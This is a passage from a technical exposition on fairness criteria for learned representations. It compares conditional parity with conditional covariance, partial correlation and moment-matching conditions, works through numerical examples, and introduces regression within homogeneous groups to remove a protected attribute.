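Suppose that within a stratum r is 1 or −1 with equal probability in group a = 0, and 3 or −3 with equal probability in group a = 1. The mean of r is zero in both groups, so conditional mean independence holds and the covariance between r and a is zero. But an employer who hires everyone with r above 2 hires half of group a = 1 and nobody from group a = 0.

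The two groups have no score in common, so the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, the maximum. A cutoff at zero would still select half of each group, so an audit at that cutoff would not detect the difference. A later predictor that squares the score produces 1 for everyone in one group and 9 for everyone in the other. If the groups are equally large, the covariance between r² and a is 2.

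This cannot happen if r is a single yes-or-no value, because conditional mean independence and conditional independence then coincide, as Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*. The result does not extend to a vector of yes-or-no values. In the earlier coin-toss example, each of the two features has a mean of one half in both groups, so the pair satisfies conditional mean independence, but the two features together determine the value of a.

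Conditional mean independence is also asymmetric. Lundborg and colleagues point out that it fails exactly when knowing a as well as z gives a better prediction of r, measured by mean squared error, than knowing z alone. Someone who wants to discriminate needs to guess a from r instead, and the corresponding condition is E[a | r, z] = E[a | z]. If a is 0 or 1, its mean is the probability that a = 1, so this reversed condition is conditional parity. In the example with scores of ±1 and ±3, knowing a person's group does not change the best prediction of the score, but knowing the score reveals the group. Covariance is symmetric, so mean independence in either direction makes it zero, but zero covariance does not guarantee mean independence in either direction.

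### Zero covariance with different means

Covariance measures only linear association, so it can be zero when the relationship is curved. Suppose a stratum contains equal numbers of younger, middle-aged and older people, coded a = −1, 0 and 1, and the score is r = a². Younger and older people then score 1, and middle-aged people score 0. The covariance is zero because E[a] = 0 and E[ra] = E[a³] = 0, but the group means differ by as much as they can for a score between 0 and 1.

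The best straight-line prediction of r from a is 2/3 for everyone, with a mean squared error of 2/9. A curve can predict r from a without error. Lundborg and colleagues give a continuous version, in which one variable is the square of another plus noise.

With only two groups there is no room for a curve. Let p be the share of the stratum in group a = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean of r in groups a = 1 and a = 0. Then E[ra | z] = pμ₁ and E[r | z] = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, so:

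Cov(r, a | z) = pμ₁ − p[pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

For the fictitious university's medical programme, where men make up 20% of applicants and have a ten-point advantage, the formula gives 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.016, which matches the direct calculation. If both groups are present in a stratum, p(1 − p) is positive, so the covariance is zero only if the means are equal. Conditional uncorrelatedness and conditional mean independence are therefore the same condition when the protected attribute has two values. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about equalized odds, where the true outcome y takes the place of z: when a has two values, requiring equal mean predictions can be read as a constraint on covariances.

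If r is also a single yes-or-no value, conditional parity is equivalent to these conditions too. Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann (2021) show in *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure* that for two binary variables, zero conditional covariance at every z is equivalent to conditional independence. An auditor who compares yes-or-no decisions for two groups can therefore test for conditional parity by checking only the covariance in each stratum. When r is a finely graded score or a vector, conditional uncorrelatedness no longer guarantees conditional parity.

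#### More than two groups

An attribute such as race has no natural order, so coding it as a single number makes the covariance depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose that r is 1 in groups A and C and 0 in group B, and that the groups are equally large. Coding A, B and C as −1, 0 and 1 gives a covariance of zero, as in the age example. Swapping the codes for B and C makes it −1/3, although nobody's score has changed.

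Separate indicators solve this problem. If pₖ is group k's share of the stratum, the covariance between r and the indicator for group k is:

Cov(r, 1[a = k] | z) = pₖ (E[r | a = k, z] − E[r | z])

These covariances are all zero only if every group's mean equals the stratum mean, so conditional uncorrelatedness again implies conditional mean independence. Bower and colleagues use race indicators in their reoffending experiment, which they restrict to two groups. A developer can keep age in its natural order and accept that a curved relationship may go undetected, or divide it into bands and use an indicator for each.

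#### Small groups and small covariances

Covariances estimated from data are seldom exactly zero, and the factor p(1 − p) makes a small value hard to interpret. In Berkeley's department A, women made up 12% of applicants and had an admission rate 20 points higher than men's, which gives a covariance of about 0.021 in size. The same gap in a department with equal numbers of men and women would give 0.05. If one group makes up 1% of a stratum, a 50-point gap gives a covariance of about 0.005.

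A single tolerance for the covariance therefore protects small groups least. Woodworth and colleagues faced the same problem when they defined approximate equalized odds. They compared error rates within each group because joint probabilities shrink with the size of the group, so a limit on them would let a predictor be arbitrarily unfair to a small enough group. For two groups, dividing the covariance by p(1 − p) gives the difference in means, which is easier to interpret.

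### Zero on average across strata

The expected conditional covariance, E[Cov(r, a | z)], averages the covariances within strata. Several tests of conditional independence estimate it, including the one in Shah and Peters (2019), *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. They note that this average is zero under conditional independence but can also be zero without it.

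The two imaginary departments from the Berkeley study show how. Each has 600 applicants, and a = 1 for men:

| Department | Men's share of applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 66.7% | 62.5% | 25.0% | +0.083 |
| Social warfare | 25.0% | 0.0% | 44.4% | −0.083 |
| Average | | | | 0 |

The average is zero although neither department treats men and women alike.

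This balance depends on the sizes of the departments. If machismatics had twice as many applicants and the same admission rates, the average would be 0.028. Scheidegger and colleagues prove more generally that some weighting of the strata gives a nonzero average exactly when the conditional covariance is nonzero in at least one stratum. One such weighting is +1 where the covariance is positive and −1 where it is negative, which gives 0.083 for these two departments.

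Offsetting biases can also arise in less contrived examples. Scheidegger and colleagues simulate two variables that both rise with a normally distributed z, one of which also depends on the square of the other. Their conditional covariance is then proportional to z, so it is positive when z is positive, negative when z is negative, and zero on average. In samples of 200, a test based on the unweighted average detected the dependence no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate, while tests based on weighted averages detected it fairly often.

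Checking more functions of r and a does not by itself solve the averaging problem. Bergen and colleagues describe weak conditional independence, which requires the expected conditional covariance to be zero for all square-integrable functions of the two variables. The imaginary departments still satisfy this condition, because every function of a yes-or-no variable is linear, so the covariances cancel whichever functions are chosen. The scores of ±1 and ±3 violate it but satisfy conditional uncorrelatedness. Therefore, neither condition implies the other.

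Letting the functions depend on z as well fixes this. Shah and Peters cite a theorem of Daudin that r and a are conditionally independent given z exactly when E[f(r, z)g(a, z)] = 0 for all square-integrable f and g whose mean is zero in every stratum. A function that depends on z can change sign between machismatics and social warfare, so the covariances in the two strata no longer cancel.

### Conditional and overall covariance

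The expected conditional covariance is one of two parts of the ordinary covariance between r and a. The law of total covariance states:

Cov(r, a) = E[Cov(r, a | z)] + Cov(E[r | z], E[a | z])

The first term is the average covariance within strata. The second is the covariance between the strata's mean scores and their group shares, which is nonzero when, for example, strata with higher mean scores also have a larger share of men. The law follows from writing Cov(r, a) as E[ra] − E[r]E[a], expressing E[ra] as the average of E[ra | z] over strata, and replacing E[ra | z] with Cov(r, a | z) + E[r | z]E[a | z].

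In the licence example, where 80% of group a = 0 and 20% of group a = 1 hold a licence, the score satisfies conditional parity, so the within-stratum term is zero. The overall covariance of −0.15 comes entirely from the between-stratum term.

Now suppose a developer wants the overall covariance to be zero and adds 0.6 to every score in group a = 1. Both groups then have a mean score of 0.8, but the scores no longer match within strata:

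| | Original score | After adding 0.6 in group a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, licence holders, a = 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean, licence holders, a = 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Mean, no licence, a = 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean, no licence, a = 1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Within-stratum part | 0 | +0.096 |
| Between-stratum part | −0.150 | −0.096 |
| Overall covariance | −0.150 | 0 |

Each stratum now has a gap of 0.6 in favour of group a = 1. One group makes up 80% of each stratum and the other 20%, so the covariance within each stratum is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.096. The between-stratum covariance offsets this exactly. A method that removes the overall covariance between r and a can therefore create a conditional covariance where there was none.

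The sizes of the two terms can differ from the unjustified and justified parts of a difference between groups. When the fictitious university favours men, the overall covariance is 0.055, with 0.016 within programmes and 0.039 between them. Half the applicants are men, so dividing by 0.25 converts these figures into a total gap of 22 percentage points, with 6.4 within programmes and 15.6 between them. Žliobaitė and colleagues instead counted 10 points as bad discrimination and 12 as explainable. The between-stratum term is larger than their explainable part because it uses each programme's actual admission rate, which they had warned against.

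### Zero partial correlation

Partial correlation is the condition most easily mistaken for conditional uncorrelatedness, partly because textbooks often introduce the two together. Penn State's course notes, *Multivariate Conditional Distribution and Partial Correlation*, motivate partial correlation with the relationship between blood pressure and cholesterol among people of the same age, which is a conditional correlation.

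The partial correlation between r and a given z is the correlation between the residuals of two linear regressions, one predicting r from z and the other predicting a from z. The regressions remove only the linear effect of z, so if r or a depends nonlinearly on z, part of that dependence stays in the residuals.

Suppose a factory has equal numbers of workers on its early, day and late shifts, coded z = −1, 0 and 1. Men make up 80% of the early and late shifts and 20% of the day shift. The factory pays a premium r of £9 for an early or late shift and nothing for a day shift. Everyone on the same shift receives the same premium, so conditional parity holds.

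The relationship between premium and shift is U-shaped, so a linear regression of premium on z gives a flat line at £6. The regression of being male on z is also flat, at 60%. The residuals therefore still contain the whole effect of the shift, and their correlation is about 0.58. A developer who relied on partial correlation would conclude that the factory pays men more than women for the same work.

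The opposite mistake is more worrying. If the factory deducts £5 a shift from every man's pay, the covariance within each shift becomes −£5 × 0.16 = −0.8. The partial correlation falls to exactly zero, because the deduction offsets what the straight line had missed. Applying the law of total covariance to the residuals shows why:

partial covariance = E[Cov(r, a | z)] + Cov(m(z), n(z))

Here m(z) is the part of E[r | z] that a straight line in z does not fit, and n(z) is the corresponding part of E[a | z]. With the deduction, the two terms are −0.8 and +0.8.

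The last term is zero if either conditional mean is linear in z. When z has only a few values, a developer can guarantee this by giving each value its own indicator in the regressions, because the regressions can then fit any pattern of stratum means. For the factory, this would give a partial covariance of zero without the deduction and −0.8 with it. Even then, the partial covariance is only the expected conditional covariance, so opposite biases in different strata can still cancel.

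A version of this condition exists for equalized odds. Woodworth and colleagues call it equalized correlations, and it amounts to zero partial covariance between the prediction and a given the true outcome y:

Cov(ŷ, a) · Var(y) = Cov(ŷ, y) · Cov(y, a)

They also mention zero conditional covariance given y as an intermediate option, a year before Bower and colleagues made the same kind of condition their target for representations. They write that equalized odds implies zero conditional covariance, which "generally" implies equalized correlations. The second implication always holds for a yes-or-no outcome, because any function of a two-valued variable is linear. It can fail with three or more outcomes, as the factory example shows if y replaces the shift.

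#### When the variables are jointly Gaussian

If r, a and z are jointly Gaussian, the conditional means are linear in z, the conditional covariance is the same at every z, and zero conditional covariance implies conditional independence. Zero partial correlation, conditional uncorrelatedness and conditional parity are then equivalent. Woodworth and colleagues prove the corresponding result for equalized odds and linear predictors. Ritov and colleagues rely on the same assumption to obtain full conditional parity by projecting out the direction in which a shifts r.

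Outside the Gaussian case, partial correlation is a poor guide to conditional independence. In *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence*, Korn (1984) showed that estimates of partial correlation need not approach zero even when two variables are conditionally independent. In *Partial correlation and conditional correlation as measures of conditional independence*, Baba, Shibata and Sibuya (2004) found that zero conditional correlation is more closely tied to conditional independence than zero partial correlation is. They also proved that for normal variables, the equivalence between zero conditional covariance and conditional independence still holds after any monotone transformation of each variable, such as taking exponentials.

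Partial and conditional correlation also agree for some other distributions. *Equivalence of Partial and Conditional Correlation Coefficients* (Baba and Sibuya, 2005) identifies several classes, including one in which the components have a fixed sum. But this agreement does not mean that a zero value of either correlation implies independence. Baba's slides, *Correlation and dependence*, describe the equivalence of zero correlation and independence as largely confined to the normal distribution and distributions close to it. A two-valued attribute such as group membership cannot be jointly Gaussian with anything, so developers can seldom rely on the Gaussian result for race or sex.

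### What each condition rules out

Measures with similar names can impose conditions of different strength. Conditional distance covariance, for example, differs from conditional covariance in that it is computed from the distances between pairs of observations. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in deep learning, proves that under a condition on how distance is measured, conditional distance covariance is zero only when the variables are conditionally independent. Under that condition, setting it to zero requires full conditional parity.

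The table compares conditional parity with the conditions that involve ordinary means and covariances. Each example in the last column satisfies the condition in its row.

| Condition | Does conditional parity imply it? | What it rules out | What it can still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional parity | – | Any difference between groups' distributions within a stratum | Overall differences that arise from z, such as those between groups with different shares of licence holders |
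| Conditional mean independence | Yes | Different group means within a stratum | Scores of ±1 in one group and ±3 in the other |
| Conditional uncorrelatedness | Yes | A linear trend in a within a stratum, or different means if there are two groups | A score of 1 for younger and older people and 0 for middle-aged people |
| Zero expected conditional covariance | Yes | A linear trend in a that remains after averaging over strata | Bias against women in machismatics and against men in social warfare |
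| Zero partial correlation | No | A linear association between r and a after linear adjustment for z | A deduction of £5 a shift from every man's pay |
| Zero overall covariance | No | A linear trend in a across the population, or different overall means if there are two groups | A gap of 0.6 between groups with the same licence status |

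## The sense in which zero conditional covariance is a first-order approximation

Conditional parity implies zero conditional covariance, but it also implies many much weaker conditions, so the implication alone does not make zero conditional covariance an approximation of parity. Bower and colleagues call the covariance condition a first-order approximation without giving an expansion or a bound on the error. Results from other papers give the phrase three precise meanings, based on the functions of r and a that a developer checks, the moments that have to match, and the average output of linear predictors. Some of these results do not mention strata, so applying them within each stratum is a further step. None of the papers expands a curved predictor, but a short calculation with Taylor's theorem shows how large the error can be.

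### Checking linear functions instead of all functions

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, apply Daudin's theorem to learned representations. Under that theorem, r ⊥ a | z exactly when

E[f(r, z) · g(a, z)] = 0

for all square-integrable functions f and g (those whose squares have a finite average) that average zero in every stratum.

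One direction is immediate. If r and a are independent within a stratum, the average of f·g there is the average of f times the average of g, which is zero. For the other direction, take any set B of representations, any group k and any set C of strata, and choose:

f = 1[r ∈ B] − P(r ∈ B | z)
g = (1[a = k] − P(a = k | z)) · 1[z ∈ C]

The equation then means the covariance between having a representation in B and belonging to group k is zero on average over C. Because C can be any set of strata, the covariance must be zero in every stratum. This holds for every B and k, so r and a are conditionally independent.

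Pogodin and colleagues use a simpler form in which f depends only on r and need not average zero in each stratum. Subtracting f's average within each stratum would change nothing, because g already averages zero there.

Conditional uncorrelatedness comes from putting linear functions into this form. Let f be one component of r, written rⱼ, and let g = c(z) · (a − E[a | z]), where c is any weighting of the strata. The equation becomes:

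E[c(z) · Cov(rⱼ, a | z)] = 0

If the equation holds for every weighting, the covariance is zero in every stratum. Conditional uncorrelatedness is therefore Daudin's condition restricted to functions that are linear in r and in a but depend on z in any way. With equal weights only, the equation requires only that the expected conditional covariance be zero. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) uses this weaker condition as a training penalty and reports that it is easy to compute and works well in practice.

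An example shows what the linear functions can miss. Suppose a stratum contains two groups of equal size that take a test. In group a = 0, half score 40 and half score 60. In group a = 1, 80% score 45 and 20% score 70.

| Function of the score | Average, a = 0 | Average, a = 1 | Covariance with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| r² | 2,600 | 2,600 | 0 |
| r³ | 140,000 | 141,500 | 375 |
| 1 if r is above 42, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
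| 1 if r is above 65, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The groups have the same mean and variance, so their average scores and average squared scores are equal. Their average cubed scores differ, as do their pass rates when the pass mark is 42 or 65.

When a has two values, the only choice left is the function of r and z. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, prove that r ⊥ a | z exactly when, for every square-integrable function h(r, z),

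Q(h) = E[1(a = 1) · P(a = 0 | z) · h(r, z)] − E[1(a = 0) · P(a = 1 | z) · h(r, z)] = 0

This expression is less strange than it looks. If p is the share of a stratum in group a = 1, averaging within strata gives:

Q(h) = E[ p(1 − p) · (E[h | a = 1, z] − E[h | a = 0, z]) ] = E[Cov(h(r, z), a | z)]

Q(h) is the expected conditional covariance between a and the chosen function h. Xu and colleagues limit h to values between 0 and 1 and train a neural network to find the h that makes Q largest. The best h equals 1 for representations that are more common in group a = 1 and 0 for the rest. The largest Q is therefore the average over strata of p(1 − p) times the total variation distance between the groups. If the test-takers were the whole population, any linear h would give Q = 0, but the largest Q would be 0.25, the highest value possible, because the two groups have no score in common.

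Kernel methods can check many functions at once because each kernel, a measure of similarity between two points, corresponds to a set of functions. Pogodin and colleagues combine the covariances for all of these functions into one number, and prove that with rich enough kernels, such as Gaussian ones, it is zero exactly when r ⊥ a | z. With linear kernels for r and a but a rich kernel for z, it would be zero exactly when r and a are conditionally uncorrelated given z.

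*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) notes that distance covariance is closely related to these kernel measures, and penalises it when training fair representations because it is zero only under independence. *DISCO* penalises a conditional version, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 to make it easier to optimise.

### Matching the first moments

Moments, the averages of powers and products of variables, give a second meaning to "first-order". Aswani and Olfat (2019), in *Optimization Hierarchy for Fair Statistical Decision Problems*, approach independence through a series of increasingly strict moment conditions. Level (g, h) of their hierarchy requires, up to a small tolerance, that

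E[aᵐ rᑫ] = E[aᵐ] · E[rᑫ] for m = 1, …, g and q = 1, …, h

Each equation sets the covariance between a power of a and a power of r to zero. Level (1,1) is ordinary zero covariance, and level (1,2) also requires zero covariance between a and r². If r is a vector, rᑫ stands for all products of q components, with repeats allowed. For a 300-component representation and a yes-or-no attribute, there are 300 equations at q = 1 and 45,150 more at q = 2.

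The hierarchy has no strata. Replacing each average with an average within a stratum gives a conditional version, in which level (1,1) is conditional uncorrelatedness. Aswani and Olfat give a formula for equalized odds, but as printed it conditions on the protected attribute itself, so every predictor satisfies it.

Higher levels detect some of the differences that covariance misses. In the age example, the score has zero covariance with age but a covariance of 2/9 with squared age, so it violates level (2,1). In the coin-toss example, where two features together reveal a person's group, the average product of the features is 1/2 in one group and 0 in the other, which violates level (1,2).

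If a is coded 0 or 1, raising it to a power doesn't change it, so only levels (1, h) matter. Level (1, h) requires the two groups within a stratum to have the same first h moments. Level (1,1) requires equal means, level (1,2) adds equal variances and covariances, and level (1,3) adds equal skewness. The test scores above satisfy levels (1,1) and (1,2) but not (1,3).

The second step came from practical work. In *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, Olfat and Aswani (2017) studied a classifier that applies a cutoff to a weighted sum of features. They observed that an existing covariance constraint, which they called "fairly weak", only makes the groups' mean scores nearly equal, and they added a constraint to make the variances nearly equal too.

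#### Convergence to independence

Aswani and Olfat prove that r and a are independent exactly when every mixed moment is the product of the separate moments of r and a, provided that the moment generating function E[exp(s·r + t·a)] is finite for all s and t close to zero. The proof expands this function as a power series with the moments as coefficients. If every mixed moment factors in this way, the function is also a product of one factor for r and one for a, which happens only under independence.

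The moments of a bounded or normal variable determine its distribution. This is not true of the cube of a normal variable, because other distributions have exactly the same moments. If r followed the cube's distribution in one group and one of these other distributions in the second group, all of its moments would match across the groups, but its distributions would still differ.

With a finite sample, a developer also has to choose a level and a tolerance. Aswani and Olfat consider predictors that are weighted sums of fixed features with bounded weights. For bounded data, they show that the set of predictors satisfying the constraints converges to the set of predictors whose output is independent of a. This requires the level to grow logarithmically with the sample size, and the tolerances to shrink to zero slowly enough to allow for sampling error. When the tails of the data are no heavier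 than a normal distribution's, the level has to grow more slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the sample size. They conclude that small levels are appropriate in practice.

This result concerns the limit and does not bound the error at level (1,1). The paper also states a bound for fixed levels, but the proof leaves out terms such as Cov(a, r²), which level (1,1) does not control. The paper therefore does not supply the bound missing from Bower and colleagues' work.

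#### What higher levels gained in experiments

Aswani and Olfat tested the hierarchy on several classification and regression tasks and on morphine dosing. The dosing study used 7,156 prescriptions for 4,612 intensive-care patients. They chose insurance type (private or government) as the protected attribute rather than gender or ethnicity, because there can be medical reasons to consider those when prescribing opioids. The loss function penalised underdosing twice as heavily as overdosing by the same amount.

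An intermediate setting at level (1,1) improved fairness by 45% and increased the loss by 0.5%. The fairest setting at level (1,2) improved fairness by 70% and increased the loss by 1.5%. The fairness measure compared whole distributions, so the gain at level (1,1) shows that matching means can remove much of a difference in practice. But comparing the two gains does not isolate the benefit of matching second moments, because the level (1,1) setting was a compromise between fairness and loss, while the level (1,2) setting was the fairest available. The experiments also tested independence without conditioning, so they do not show how much of a difference would remain within strata.

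Higher levels are harder to optimise. For these predictors, the constraints at q = 1 are linear in the weights, so a convex fitting problem stays convex. The constraints at q = 2 are differences of convex functions, and the algorithms that handle them may stop at a suboptimal solution.

### Equal averages for every linear predictor

The meaning most relevant to later users of a representation concerns linear predictors, whose output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the components of r. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing an attribute from a representation, considers an attribute with one 0-or-1 indicator per group. It proves that several conditions are equivalent, including these four:

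1. Every component of r has zero covariance with every group indicator.
2. The mean of r is the same in every group.
3. Every linear predictor has the same average output in every group.
4. No linear predictor of a from r has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

The earlier formula for group indicators shows that the first two are equivalent. The second implies the third because the average output of a linear predictor depends only on the average of r. Conversely, each component of r is itself the output of a linear predictor, so if all linear predictors have equal averages, all components do too.

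Equal group means imply the fourth condition by Jensen's inequality. Under a convex loss, replacing each person's representation with their group's mean cannot increase a linear predictor's expected loss. If the group means are equal, everyone then has the same representation, so the predictor can only make a constant guess. The proof of the converse uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. If the means differ, a predictor that puts a small weight on the difference improves on the constant guess.

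*LEACE* states the theorem for a whole population, but it also applies within each stratum, since each has its own joint distribution of r and a. When a consists of group indicators, conditional uncorrelatedness holds exactly when every linear predictor has the same average output for each group within every stratum. The predictor's weights may differ between strata, because z is constant within each one. For example, if conditional uncorrelatedness holds and a lender estimates losses as a weighted sum of the components of r, the average estimate for applicants with the same z will be the same in every group.

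The fourth condition has a similar version within strata. A linear probe that also receives z cannot achieve a lower cross-entropy than a guess based on each group's share of the stratum. A probe trained on the whole population without z can still do better than a guess based on each group's share of the population, because r may contain information about z, as the score does in the licence example.

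Under these results, the groups have equal average scores, but not necessarily equal shares of people above a cutoff. *LEACE* calls the third condition statistical parity, which usually means equal acceptance rates, but defines the term by the average output. In the test example, both groups average 50, yet a pass mark of 42 passes everyone in group a = 1 and half of group a = 0. Guessing a = 1 for every score above 42 and a = 0 otherwise is right 75% of the time. This does not contradict the fourth condition, because the error rate of a yes-or-no guess is not a convex loss.

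Olfat and Aswani start from a constraint on the share of each group above every possible cutoff, then replace the jump at the cutoff with a straight line. This replacement removes the cutoff and leaves a constraint on the difference in group means.

### The remaining gap for curved predictors

Many later predictors are not linear. To see what conditional uncorrelatedness does for them, let r have one component and let f be a smooth predictor. Suppose there are two groups, so that both have the stratum mean μ. A Taylor expansion around μ gives:

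f(r) = f(μ) + f′(μ)(r − μ) + ½f″(μ)(r − μ)² + remainder

The first term is the same for everyone, and the second averages zero in each group because the means are equal. If σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances in groups a = 1 and a = 0, the difference in average output is therefore:

E[f(r) | a = 1, z] − E[f(r) | a = 0, z] = ½f″(μ)(σ₁² − σ₀²) + remainder

If |f‴| never exceeds M, the remainder is at most M/6 times the sum of the two groups' averages of |r − μ|³. A simpler bound on the whole gap, ½K(σ₁² + σ₀²), requires only that |f″| never exceed K.

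Suppose r is a count of earlier misdemeanours that, within a stratum, follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 in group a = 0 and mean 4 in group a = 1. A developer subtracts each group's mean, so both groups now average zero. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, and subtracting a constant does not change the variance, so the variances are still 1 and 4. If a later predictor applies f(r) = r + 0.1r² to the centred count, its average output is 0.1 in group a = 0 and 0.4 in group a = 1. The gap of 0.3 matches the formula exactly because the third derivative of f is zero.

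If everyone's distance from the mean were halved, the variances would be 0.25 and 1, and the gap would fall to 0.075, a quarter of its former size. A gap caused by a difference in means would roughly halve. The approximation is therefore first-order in the usual sense, because its error shrinks faster than the spread of representations within a stratum, which is the quantity assumed to be small. The approximation is good if people in the same stratum have similar representations, or if the predictor is close to linear over the range they cover. Shrinking all the representations does not help by itself, because a vendor can scale them back up before using them.

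For a vector, the second-order term also depends on the covariances between components:

½ Σᵢⱼ (∂²f/∂rᵢ∂rⱼ) · (difference between the groups in Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ))

In the coin-toss example, the covariance between the two features is 1/4 in group a = 0 and −1/4 in group a = 1. If the predictor multiplies the features together, the formula correctly gives a gap of −1/2. Matching each component's variance across groups is therefore not enough, and a developer would have to match the whole covariance matrix.

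If the groups' means, variances and covariances all match, the expansion of the gap starts with the third-order term, which depends on skewness. Matching each further order of moments removes one more term. For the test scores, the first two terms vanish, and the third gives a gap of 1,500 for the predictor r³, as in the table.

### Why cutoffs are different

The expansion does not cover cutoffs, which hiring, lending and detention decisions often apply to a score. A cutoff is a step function, and its derivatives are zero away from the jump, so the formula would predict no gap. In the misdemeanour example, however, a rule that flags anyone at least three above their group's average flags 1.9% of group a = 0 and 11.1% of group a = 1.

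Smoothing the step does not solve the problem. A logistic curve, 1/(1 + exp(−k(r − t))), approximates a cutoff at t more closely as its steepness k increases. Its largest second derivative is about 0.096k², so with variances of 1 and 4 the simpler bound on the gap is about 0.24k². At k = 1 the bound is 0.24, which is informative. At k = 2 it is 0.96, which is almost uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

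Even if the groups' variances also match, their pass rates can differ widely. Suppose that 95% of one group score 51 and 5% score 31, while 95% of the other group score 49 and 5% score 69. Both groups have a mean of 50 and a variance of 19. With a pass mark of 50, 95% of the first group pass, compared with 5% of the second.

### When the approximation is exact

Conditional uncorrelatedness is equivalent to conditional parity for jointly Gaussian data because, given a and z, r has a normal distribution with mean

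E[r | a, z] = α + βa + γz

and a covariance matrix that is the same for all values of a and z. The protected attribute affects r only through β, which for a single-number attribute equals Cov(r, a | z)/Var(a | z). Zero conditional covariance therefore makes β zero, and the distribution of r no longer depends on a. In terms of the expansion, the groups have the same variance and the same higher moments, so every later term cancels, and even cutoffs select equal shares. Shah and Peters describe Daudin's theorem as an extension of this Gaussian result, in which checking linear functions is enough.

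The same reasoning applies whenever a shifts the distribution of r within a stratum without otherwise changing it. Equal means then imply equal distributions, even if a has only two values and r is not normal. Normality within each group is not sufficient, since two normal distributions with the same mean can have different variances.

The model that Bower and colleagues use has this property. In the notation used so far, it is

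r = Aa + Bz + e

where A and B are matrices of coefficients and e is normally distributed noise with the same distribution whatever the values of a and z. Within a stratum, Bz is constant, so a only shifts r. Subtracting the true Aa leaves Bz + e, whose distribution given z does not depend on a. This satisfies conditional parity in full, not just to first order, although the paper claims only the weaker condition. The argument does not need the noise to be normal, only independent of a and z.

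Their reoffending data cannot fit this model exactly, because they include counts and a yes-or-no variable for whether the current charge is a felony. Suppose that, in some stratum, 60% of group a = 0 and 70% of group a = 1 face a felony charge (coded 1) and the rest a misdemeanour charge (coded 0). Subtracting 0.1 from everyone in group a = 1 gives both groups a mean of 0.6, so the covariance is zero. But the values are now 0 and 1 in one group and −0.1 and 0.9 in the other, so this variable alone identifies every person's group.

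## Removing the protected attribute by regression within homogeneous groups

If a shifts r by a fixed amount, subtracting that amount leaves r and a conditionally uncorrelated. The shift is hard to estimate because an ordinary regression of r on a also picks up differences that come from z, which is usually unobserved. Bower and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing people they believe share the same permissible attributes, even when nobody can measure them.

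### The model

The model has two equations:

r = Aa + Bz + e
z = Γa + w

The first equation is the one from the previous section, with coefficients A and B and noise e. The second allows z to differ between groups, and w is the part of z that a does not predict. In the reoffending experiment, a is race and z is a person's true propensity to choose to commit a crime. Bower and colleagues regard Bz as the ideal cleaned representation, but a developer cannot compute it without observing z.

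Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

r = (A + BΓ)a + Bw + e

A regression of r on a across the whole population therefore estimates A + BΓ instead of A. Suppose that a is 0 or 1, r = 2a + 3z + noise and z = 0.5a + noise. The direct effect of a is 2, but the groups' average scores differ by 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. Subtracting 3.5a leaves

r′ = −1.5a + 3z + noise

The groups now have the same overall average, but among people with the same z, those in group a = 1 score 1.5 points lower. The adjustment in the licence example, which added 0.6 to one group's scores, had the same defect.

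### Origins in gene-expression data

The model comes from genetics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in tissue samples. The measurements are affected by the disease under study and also by the laboratory, the equipment and the day. Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015), in *Correcting gene expression data when neither the unwanted variation nor the factor...*, model the measurements as the sum of a linear effect of the factor of interest, a linear effect of the unwanted factors, and noise. Jeffrey Leek and John Storey introduced this model for gene expression in 2008, and a family of methods called RUV, for "removing unwanted variation", is based on it. Bower and colleagues replace the unwanted factors with the protected attribute and the factor of interest with the permissible attributes.

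Confounding causes the same problem in both fields. If a laboratory processes all its treated samples on one day and all its untreated samples on the next, removing the difference between days also removes the effect of the treatment.

RUV methods separate the two kinds of variation using either negative control genes or replicates. The factor of interest does not affect negative control genes, so any pattern in them must be unwanted. Replicates are samples of the same tissue measured under different conditions. The disease is the same in both measurements, so it cannot explain a difference between them. Bower and colleagues describe their method as the "transpose" of the one with control genes, because theirs selects people (the rows of the data) and the older method selects genes (the columns). The replicate method also selects rows, so it is more similar to theirs.

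Jacob and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data with 100 samples, 10,000 genes and ten further samples measured twice. They measured error as the squared distance from the correctly cleaned data, divided by the size of those data. Without correction, the error was about 0.67. When the wanted and unwanted factors were nearly independent, the simplest control-gene method, which removes everything the estimated unwanted factors can predict, cut the error to 0.17, and the replicate method cut it to 0.32. When the two factors coincided completely, the control-gene method gave 0.67, almost no improvement, while the replicate method gave 0.30. Comparing like with like therefore helps a great deal under confounding, but is somewhat less accurate without it.

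The method depends on replicates that differ in their unwanted factors, as they did in this simulation. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* explains that a version of the replicate method can remove only the unwanted variation that appears within replicates. Similarly, a regression on people who all have the same race cannot estimate the effect of race on r.

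### Homogeneous groups

The counterpart of a set of replicates is a homogeneous group, a set of samples whose representations differ mostly because their protected attributes differ. Ideally, everyone in the group has exactly the same z. Let a tilde mark a value from which the group's average has been subtracted, so that r̃ is the difference between a person's representation and the average in their group. The first equation of the model then becomes

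r̃ = Aã + Bz̃ + ẽ

and if everyone in the group shares the same z, z̃ is zero and the middle term disappears. What remains depends only on the protected attribute and noise.

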